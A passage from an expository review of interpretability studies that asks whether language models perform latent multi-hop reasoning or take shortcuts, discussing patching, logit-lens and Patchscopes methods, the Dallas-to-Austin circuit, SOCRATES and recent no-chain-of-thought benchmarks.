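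The rules distinguish the two models better on related words, where the models' pass rates average about 68% and 35%, for an AUROC of 66%. With unrelated words, both models usually pass. A researcher who used only unrelated words would see high pass rates for the schema-trained model and might conclude that the test worked well.

In these false passes, the schema word did change the model's preference, which probably explains much of the 59%. Language models often favour words that have just appeared in their prompt, and this model could have kept some of that tendency from its earlier training on children's stories. Adding the schema at test time also cut its exactly correct queries from 72.1% to 10.4%, so the schema clearly affects the model, though not in a useful way. The passes still count as false because the rules detect this influence without showing that the model looked up the right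 name.

The wording of the rules makes this worse. Because the sensitivity rule uses the absolute value of Δ, an example passes even if the correct schema word pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The recovery rule adds less than it seems to, because the two prompts differ in only one word. Nanda points out in a worked example in *Attribution Patching* that, before the first layer, all the information about such a difference is at the changed token. Restoring that token's state there turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, whatever the model does next. A patch slightly later misses only what other positions have already copied. Many examples that pass the sensitivity rule could therefore pass the other two by recovering at the same early layer. The first three layers did account for 89% of the schema-trained model's passes, which Habibi and colleagues read as a sign of a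 reusable circuit.

The logit difference can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it may rise because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, not because the right answer's has risen, as can happen when a patch damages the model in general. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

Another limitation is that patching one place at a time generally can't show whether a component's effect would stay the same if another component changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. In 171 of their 185 runs on three pretrained models, the interaction they looked for was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched two places together. The interaction may still be small. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence, changing an earlier head altered a later head's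 effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. But calling several parts a circuit is a claim about how they work together, which the three rules don't test.

The control model is a strength of the experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical analysis appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. It cites similar findings in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running the whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism. The model trained without the schema meets that requirement, and it is a more demanding control than a random network because it has learned the task's vocabulary. Without this control, the 76% would look like good evidence of a schema-checking circuit.

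Ordinary accuracy separated the two models better than the rules did. Habibi and colleagues compare the rules' 17-point gap with the gap of about 5 points in correct names, but the gap in exactly correct queries was 22 points (94.0% against 72.1%). When they withheld the schema from the model trained with it, its exactly correct queries fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the schema, and the test requires no access to the model's internals.

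### Memorised answers that depend on reasoning

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained models on reasoning tasks but included some wrong answers that the models could only memorise. A four-layer model learned addition from 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers. An eight-layer model learned single facts about invented people, along with 6,400 two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. For the sums, every digit of the wrong answer differed from the correct digit. By the end of training, both models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still solved nearly all new problems.

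The addition model learned to add before it learned the errors. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After about 5,000 steps, it began to give the wrong labels instead.

Even after the switch, the correct result could still be read from the model's earlier layers. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer. In the second-to-last layer, it gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. By the last layer, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. For the two-hop questions, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from activations. In a middle layer, it recovered the correct answer to just over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by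 guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger model that they trained from scratch, showed the same sequence on addition.

The model might have been computing the correct result without using it. To check, Du and colleagues removed information about the bridge entity from the residual stream. In a question about who Adam's mentor has a crush on, the bridge entity is the mentor, Drew. A model needs to identify Drew to work out the answer, but it could recite a memorised answer without doing so. The researchers found the directions from which a probe could identify the bridge entity, and removed them until the probe's accuracy fell below 10%. The memorised wrong answers became substantially less likely, especially when the removal was in layer 2, but this drop was larger for correct answers to new questions.

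Other interventions gave similar results. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, produced a circuit for reasoned answers that lay largely inside the circuit for memorised ones. Disabling the heads that read the person and the two relations severely harmed reasoned answers and harmed memorised ones less. An indicator could perhaps use this difference in degree, but these results are averages, and the indicator would need a threshold that works for single answers.

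For addition, Du and colleagues also traced how the model replaces the correct result. It had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108 instead of 7564. One influential neuron normally responds to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, but memorisation had reduced its activity on this one problem from 2.07 to 0.18. Many such small exceptions together produce the wrong answer while leaving the general method intact. When the researchers restored MLP activations from before memorisation, the model favoured the memorised answers much less but could still add.

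A reasoning circuit can be active, and the answer can even depend on it, when the model did not reach the answer by reasoning. The model seems to use the bridge entity, Drew, as one of several cues for recalling the wrong answer. An ablation test would show that the answer depends on Drew, and a researcher could easily take this as proof that the model had reasoned from Drew to Drew's crush.

This may not happen with every kind of memorisation. Both models could reason before they memorised the errors, so they had a working circuit to build on. In grokking, memorisation comes first, and the memorised answers may not depend on a reasoning circuit. The errors were also random, whereas shortcuts in ordinary text usually follow frequent associations. Du and colleagues add that larger models may behave differently.

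### Arithmetic in fixed and shuffled order

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", with up to five steps and no written working. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so there were 23 possible answers. They used two versions of the training data, which differed only in whether the premises were in the order of calculation or shuffled. Unlike in the database experiment, the training data don't show which method a model learned, so the researchers had to infer it.

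The model trained in fixed order solved all new problems of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training included no six- or seven-step problems. To find out how, Lin, Xie and colleagues changed a number in the first step and patched the resulting activations into the original run. The effects were concentrated at the end of each step and moved to deeper layers from one step to the next, as they would if the model calculated one result after another.

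They then tested whether those activations held the intermediate results. In "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", the value of d is 15. Changing the first two steps to "a=4+1, d=a+10" leaves d at 15, while "a=4+1, d=a+4" makes it 9. If the model passes on only the value of d, patches from later positions should have little effect when d is still 15. As predicted, the effect faded from the third step onwards when d stayed the same, and was stronger when d changed. They also limited how far back each token could attend, and the results supported this account. The model failed completely when tokens could attend only to the current step, and recovered quickly once they could attend to the previous step's result.

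The model trained on shuffled premises solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and its accuracy varied with the number of steps that subtracted a variable. It got at least 90% right when there were no such steps, between 9% and 20% with one, and 3–4% with two, which is about what guessing would give. Lin, Xie and colleagues explain this by a shortcut in which the model adds and subtracts the numbers as they appear. For the problem above, it can compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 without working out b. If the second step were "b=3−a", the 6 and the 2 would have to be subtracted, and the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The fixed-order model's accuracy hardly varied with the number of subtracted variables.

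Patching supported the explanation, although it was done on a different model, a larger pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on the shuffled problems. In three-step problems without a subtracted variable, only the number tokens and the output position affected the answer. When a variable was subtracted, its token also affected the answer. The model therefore seems to use an intermediate value on some problems and skip it on others, so a single verdict on the model would be wrong for many of its answers.

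Models can also rely on the shortcut to different degrees. Training on ten times as many five-step templates raised one model's accuracy from about 25% to about 45% on problems in which every possible variable was subtracted. Lin, Xie and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, but the improvement could also mean that the model was learning the steps slowly. They found the same weakness in 2024 models, including GPT-4o, whose accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose. This evidence is behavioural, since they did not examine those models' internals.

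They call even the fixed-order model's method a shortcut, because it relies on each variable coming from the previous step and doesn't need to track variable names. That seems too strict for the question here, because the model computes intermediate results and uses them, which is genuine multi-step reasoning as defined above. This holds even if the method works for only one arrangement of the premises.

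In their patching experiments, replacing single layers had only marginal effects, so they replaced blocks of two layers and two tokens. A rule that requires recovery at a single layer could therefore miss a calculation spread across layers and tokens, and fail a model that does reason.

### Which sense of engagement survives

Activity is the weakest indicator of the three senses of engagement, because the addition model computed correct sums that it didn't output. Causal dependence is better but still insufficient, because the memorised two-hop answers depended on the bridge entity, and the schema that the other model wasn't trained for changed that model's preferences.

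Correct execution can still serve as a criterion for genuine reasoning, but only if it includes the step from the intermediate result to the answer. On a mislabelled question, a model can identify Drew correctly and still give an answer that doesn't follow from Drew. Comparing the answer with the intermediate result reveals this because the memorised answers are wrong. If a model had memorised a correct answer, as it might from a leaked benchmark, reasoning and recall would give the same answer, and the comparison could not distinguish them.

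To tell the routes apart, the experimenter would then need a swap like France for Italy. The test with d fixed at 15 comes close because it separates the value of d from the numbers that produced it. Du and colleagues removed the bridge entity but did not replace it with another person. Replacing Drew in a mislabelled question would show whether the model names the new person's crush or keeps giving the answer it memorised.

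## Tracing two-step factual recall in pretrained models

Researchers have also looked for two-hop circuits in pretrained models, which were not trained specifically for two-hop questions. Most of these studies use factual questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower, and some swap the bridge entity, which Du and colleagues did not do.

### Testing each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from facts in Wikidata. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is his mother, Lula. They wanted to know whether a route through Stevie Wonder exists, even if other routes contribute more to the answer.

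To measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity, they defined an internal entity recall score. It applies the logit lens at the end of the phrase that describes the entity, here "the singer of 'Superstition'":

EntRec(ℓ) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(ℓ)) W)[b].

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its final step, and W is the matrix that converts a state into logits. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and b is the first token of the bridge entity's name. If layer 20 gives "Stevie" a probability of 1%, the score is log 0.01, or about −4.6, and stronger recall brings it closer to zero. The score uses only the first token, so it doesn't distinguish Stevie Wonder from Stevie Nicks.

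To test for the first hop, Yang and colleagues compared each prompt with a version that describes someone else, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They counted the first hop as present if Stevie Wonder scored higher with the original prompt than with the altered one. This would happen half the time by chance.

For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the model draw more on what it knows about him. They moved the state slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest,

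x̂ = x + α ∇EntRec(x),

and compared the output with the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score for the two outputs is

−½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂),

where p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities the model gives to each next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution predicts the other badly. The second hop counted as present if consistency rose as α increased from zero. Chance is again 50%, which they confirmed on a model with random weights.

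| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. In the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both tests when the song was replaced and 38% when the relation was replaced, compared with 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, multiplying their separate pass rates would predict 45% and 40%. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but it gives no sign that prompts that pass the first test are more likely to pass the second. A single circuit that carried out both hops would probably produce such a link.

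The results varied greatly by question type. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. Yang and colleagues describe these types as using the route in more than 80% of prompts, but 80% was their threshold for a single hop. The threshold for both hops was 64% (0.8 squared). Questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president passed the 64% threshold in all three models.

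These tests give better evidence that a route exists than that an answer came from it. The second-hop test records only the direction of a very small change, so a prompt can pass even if Stevie Wonder has almost no influence on the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that the tests could also miss reasoning spread over several layers or positions, because they look at one layer and one position at a time. The study also included questions that a model could answer by association, which some of the same researchers later tried to exclude with a dataset called SOCRATES.

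### When the second hop starts too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the network each hop happens. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. From 82,020 questions, they removed those that a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

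Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity could be decoded. On questions that the six models answered correctly, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46–75% of cases and the answer at the final "is" in 71–86%. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. The researchers also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last position. Combined with the decoding results, this showed that information transfers between the two positions mostly in the middle layers. The model seems to identify Lennon early, pass information about him to the end of the question, and find Yoko Ono later.

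This order may explain why a model can store both facts and still fail. If it identifies Lennon too late, only the upper layers remain for the second hop, and they may not store the fact about his wife. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes, at layer 11.9. But the gap was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

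Whether Patchscopes could decode the bridge entity at all was an even worse predictor of a correct answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, it decoded the entity at "Imagine" in 46% of correct answers and 46% of failures. In Pythia 6.9B, it did so slightly more often in failures (78%) than in correct answers (75%).

Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to test whether the second hop starts too late. An experimenter runs the question and saves the state at one position after a late layer, such as layer 20. They then run the question again and replace the state at that position after an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one. The later layers run as usual, so the saved state passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. If it already represents Lennon, the layers that store facts about him can now supply Yoko Ono.

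Back-patching corrected the answers to 32% to 66% of failed questions, depending on the model and position. In LLaMA 3 8B, it corrected 39% at "Imagine" and 47% at the last position. This fits Zhang and colleagues' later finding that small models combine facts better when they pass their output through the same layers again.

However, a question counted as rescued if back-patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some rescues could be accidental. Patching in states from unrelated questions would show how many. Biran and colleagues present the figures as evidence of back-patching's potential and don't propose it as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

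### The Dallas experiment

Decoding shows where an entity appears but not how the model gets from one entity to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced those connections in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin", and then grouped features with related meanings by hand.

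In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both feed into "say Austin". Another path goes directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut on this prompt.

The researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The two parts of the question therefore have partly separate effects, consistent with the graph.

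They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features, which they had found by tracing the same question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They also swapped in places that are not US states, and sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into a circuit that was working on a US state.

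This is the same kind of intervention as swapping France for Italy, but on a production model, and it is strong evidence that the model can use the state to choose the capital. It does not show how much the Texas features contributed to the original answer. Lindsey and colleagues set the inhibited features to a negative multiple of their normal value instead of zero, which pushed the model away from Texas as well as removing it. This could overwhelm the direct path from Dallas to Austin even if that path normally contributes a lot.

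Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose their published examples, which also include addition and written reasoning that misrepresents the computation, from the successes, and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Used as an indicator, the method would therefore be inconclusive for most answers, and the lack of a clear graph would not mean that the model had used a shortcut.

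The Dallas result holds beyond Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons instead of transcoder features. Automatic tracing selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the categories in Claude. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the group for the general concept of a state was the only intervention that did not change the top answer. In both models, people had to interpret and group the components, a step that *ADAG* (2026) automates.

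### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Most of this evidence concerns two-hop questions, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four hops. If a model works out one hop after another, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the end of the subject's name and for the answer at the end of the question. They included only questions where the model got both the full question and each individual fact right.

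| Llama 3 8B | First bridge entity (average earliest layer) | Final answer (average earliest layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues found that in four-hop questions, the answer became decodable before the first bridge entity on average, which they call layer-order inversion. They saw no inversion on average in two-hop questions, but the answer still came first in 37% of those where both entities were decodable. These cases matter for judging single answers, even if the average looks sequential.

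The inversion is less clear than it appears in the table. In GPT-J, four-hop answers appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity at 5.4. Decoding from early layers is also noisy. Patchscopes sometimes produces common names, such as countries or cities, that match an entity by coincidence, and one such match is enough to make an entity seem to appear early. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of decoded texts that were least similar to the question, the gap for four-hop questions in Llama 3 fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A version of the filter applied to each question separately left a gap of 0.8.

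Liu and colleagues propose a recall-and-extract account of the inversion, in which early MLP blocks recall many facts that fit the context, each with some probability, and attention in later layers selects the ones relevant to the answer. Recall happens across layers at a single token and across tokens as the words of the question accumulate. By the end of a question about the capital of an author's country, a model might favour London before it has identified the author. Liu and colleagues compare this early recall to intuition.

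They write the probability of an answer as a sum over the possible routes to it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question).

As an invented example, if the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 70% and is right 90% of the time, while direct recall has a weight of 30% and is right 50% of the time, the total probability of a right answer is 0.63 + 0.15, or 78%. About four-fifths of that comes from the hop-by-hop route. Liu and colleagues do not estimate such weights for real questions, but the formula shows how a model could both reason and guess on the same question, as the two paths in the Dallas graph also suggest.

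The account also suggests that back-patching may work by strengthening early recall of the answer, rather than by giving the second hop more layers. Biran and colleagues' rescue rates fit either explanation.

### Readable is not the same as used

An answer that is readable at layer 4 may have no effect on what the model finally outputs. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the subject's name in one run and copying single activations from that run into a normal one. They measured the effect as

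effect = P(normal run) − P(patched run),

where P is the probability of the correct answer. In Llama 3, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens had much less effect than disrupting the subject. In GPT-J, the last tokens mattered more than the subject, and their effect grew with the number of hops.

Early states at the end of the question matter least in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, which weakens the case that it reaches its four-hop answers by early recall. It may produce a guess early and still work through the facts at other positions. The GPT-J result is better evidence for a direct route, but the states at those tokens also contain the relations in the question, so disrupting them could interfere with ordinary reasoning. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact,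 which is hard to explain without another route.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) directly tested the difference between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses, with the Dallas question and others like it. The paper used Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model, which correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, the model gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

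They read the states with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer would alter the model's output, averaged over many texts. The lens can therefore detect words that later layers will use as well as words the model is about to output. At the position of the US city, it typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. A researcher using only the logit lens could easily conclude that the model identifies the state too late.

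To replace Texas with California, they removed the part of the state vector that points towards Texas and added a larger amount pointing towards California:

h′ = h − (h·t)t + s |h·t| c,

where h is the original vector, t and c are the directions for Texas and California, and s is the strength, here 4. Swaps of this kind at the city's position produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US cities. For cities elsewhere, with countries in place of states, the figure was 98%. Random changes never worked.

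Texas was also readable at the last position from layer 23 onward. The same swap there produced the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of other pairs. On the Dallas question, it made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's position and does not use the copy at the last position.

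The contrast is large, but their own experiments suggest caution about the failed swaps. They found that Jacobian-lens directions work well for changing what later tokens read but poorly for edits at the last position. The swaps may therefore have failed because they missed the form the state takes at the last position, if the model uses the state there at all.

The results for cities outside the United States show that the order of appearance can be misleading. At the last position, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of these questions. Zahedi and colleagues note that a memorised shortcut from city to capital would produce the same pattern. Yet swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer in 98% of pairs, so the model can evidently compute the capital from the country in these cases. The country may reach the last position late because the model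 has already used it elsewhere. However, as with Claude, a strong swap could override a shortcut that normally contributes to the answer.

### The same question in five languages

A model with a general method for combining facts might use the same components whatever language the question is in. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for such components in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They extended Biran and colleagues' English questions to Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept a question only if the model knew both facts in the language being tested and could not answer it in any of the five languages when the source entity or the first relation was left out.

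Kim and colleagues were looking for attention heads that carry the bridge entity into the final answer, which they call Bridge Routing Heads. Such a head should matter when the model has to find the bridge entity, but not when the question already names it. They scored each head with

score = z(I first hop) + z(I two hops) − z(I second hop),

where I is the head's estimated importance for a type of question and z puts the three types on the same scale. For the Eiffel Tower, these would ask for the tower's country, the capital of the tower's country, and the capital of France. From the high-scoring heads, they kept those whose ablation made the correct answer less likely.

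Llama had 70 heads that scored highly in every language, and Qwen had 42, out of 5,120 in each model. Each language also had its own heads, from 8 for Korean in Llama to 87 for Korean in Qwen. On average, two language-specific sets shared only 1.7% of their combined heads in Llama and 5.7% in Qwen, partly because Kim and colleagues had already excluded the heads that scored highly in every language.

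Ablating the shared heads reduced the typical probability of the correct answer by a factor of about two to eight, depending on the model and language. On the logarithmic scale that Kim and colleagues use, this effect was 39 to 89 times that of ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. Ablating the language-specific heads had smaller effects, but these were still larger than the effects of ablating random heads.

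They then took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and tried to correct its answers. Doubling the output of the shared heads fixed 37–52% of these failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10% and 5% for random heads. Scores on a general knowledge test in English changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. In many of these cases, the model evidently contained the necessary knowledge but did not use it successfully.

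The name "Bridge Routing Heads" implies that the shared heads route the bridge entity, but the evidence does not establish this. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to check for the bridge entity only in the layers that contain language-specific heads. A head's rank also depended largely on its importance for two-hop questions, which alone had a correlation of 0.96 with the full score. Some of the shared heads may therefore help answer questions in general. Replacing the bridge entity in their output would test whether they carry it, as swapping Texas for California did for the Dallas circuit.

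The strength of these heads' output would not work as an indicator either, because it differed by no more than about 1% between the model's successes and failures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the direction of the output may differ, which would mean that the heads are equally active in both cases but pass on different information.

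## Test questions from which shortcuts have been removed

The Dallas experiments show that a model can use the state to find its capital, but a strong swap may override a shortcut the model would normally take. Researchers can also use questions that offer no usable shortcut. A correct answer to such a question is itself evidence of reasoning, and researchers can check whether signs of engagement accompany it.

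### Filtering out two kinds of shortcut

One example is the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer by association, because Johansson is American and many texts mention both her and the country. It could also ignore her and guess a country that often hosts the Olympics.

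In November 2024, Yang and several of the same colleagues released SOCRATES, a dataset designed to exclude both shortcuts. To prevent association, they dropped questions whose first entity and answer appeared together in a search of 4.8 billion documents. They also removed cases in which a model could guess the answer or exploit a partial match between names. This left 7,232 test cases. In an earlier dataset, 85% of the queries could be answered by shortcuts.

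They measured latent composability, which counts only questions where the model knows both facts:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows.

A model that knows both facts for 500 questions and correctly answers 100 of them without writing any steps has a composability of 20%. Facts the model never learned therefore don't lower its score.

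The best models of 2024 composed about 80% of facts when the bridge entity was a country but only about 5% when it was a year, so an average over the whole dataset would not describe either group. A correct answer on SOCRATES is good evidence of reasoning, though not proof, because most developers don't publish their training data, and the names in the question and the answer may still appear together somewhere in it.

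### A relation between types of question

Using Patchscopes on SOCRATES questions, the researchers also recovered the bridge entity, a sign of engagement, more often for the question types with higher composability. This is some of the most direct evidence that engagement tracks reasoning in pretrained models, because the questions exclude the obvious alternatives.

However, the relation holds between types. Composability is a proportion, so a single question can't have one, and even a perfect relation across types could leave the readout useless for individual answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions through countries and 1,000 through years, with these invented results:

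| | Answered correctly | Bridge entity readable, right answers | Bridge entity readable, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through countries | 800 | 560 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Through years | 50 | 5 (10%) | 95 (10%) |

Within each type, whether the bridge entity is readable does not predict whether the answer is right. Across the two types combined, the entity is readable in 66% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but the resulting AUROC of 73% only reflects the detector's ability to recognise questions about countries.

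The evidence on individual questions is less encouraging. Biran and colleagues did compare right and wrong answers, and they could decode the bridge entity equally often in both with LLaMA 3 8B. Their shortcut filter was weaker, so some correct answers may have come from shortcuts, which could have hidden a real difference. The SOCRATES result therefore supports using a decodable bridge entity to find the kinds of question a model can reason through, but not to judge a particular answer.

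### Teaching a model facts that nobody has written

Researchers can avoid searching training data for shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They wrote 693 such chains and also trained the models on the two-hop questions for 450 of them, to teach the skill. They then tested the models on the other 243, asking, for example, in which city Russ's spouse was born.

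When the models learned the two facts in separate documents, they recalled each fact and could combine them in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to help Llama, and both failed. They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, so that the model would retrieve them in the right order. If the order of storage were the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without this help. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

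Llama did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, training on both facts together can teach the model to go directly from Russ to Showing. But it justifies the SOCRATES filter, because it shows that having both facts in one document can be enough to produce correct answers.

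The best evidence comes from questions that combine one invented fact with one real one. For example, Llama was trained on the invented fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, which gives a rough composability of 31% (20/65). Balesni and colleagues call this unequivocal evidence of latent reasoning, because no earlier text could have linked these people to the answers. That seems right for facts like the programming languages, but is less certain for countries of birth, where a name could hint at the answer. One fictional person assigned to Finland, for instance, has the common Finnish surname Virtanen.

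They don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, point to what the pretraining text includes about each person. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born. With the best of nine formats, a GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in that group who did not appear in fine-tuning. For people with only single-fact biographies, it correctly answered at most 2% in any format.

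The 76% may not reflect reasoning either. Statements that linked a person directly to the answer, without naming the friend, helped on their own, but statements that named the friend did not. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method. On three-hop questions, the model scored about 1% even for the first group. A test that only withholds questions from fine-tuning can therefore still allow shortcuts from pretraining.

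### Latent multi-hop scores in 2026

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions that connect real facts through numbers (*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, 2026). One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts would mention Tesla and radon together. Greenblatt also chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and avoided descriptions that a model might recognise as a name, such as "the 17th US president", which is used so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that it hardly counts as a hop.

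The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens, which carry no information about the answer.

| | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. No model did clearly better than chance on four. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its errors without written reasoning. It did worse than the older Opus 4 in that setting, so latent reasoning doesn't improve with every release.

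A correct answer is stronger evidence of reasoning when the model scores well on the test. If a model guesses correctly 5% of the time when it fails to reason, lucky guesses would make up less than 4% of Gemini's correct two-hop answers with filler, but about half of GPT-4's. Researchers who want to compare engagement with reasoned answers should therefore use a high-scoring model.

The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it, counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

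Adding one dependent step can make a question much harder. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can look up two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added the numbers.

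*Physics of Language Models* (2026) suggests that latent reasoning appears only in fairly large training runs. It tested models on birth-year questions that require identifying an intermediate person. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most other models scored close to chance. These transformers lost most of their advantage when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. All the models scored at least 99.1% on the one-hop version without such text.

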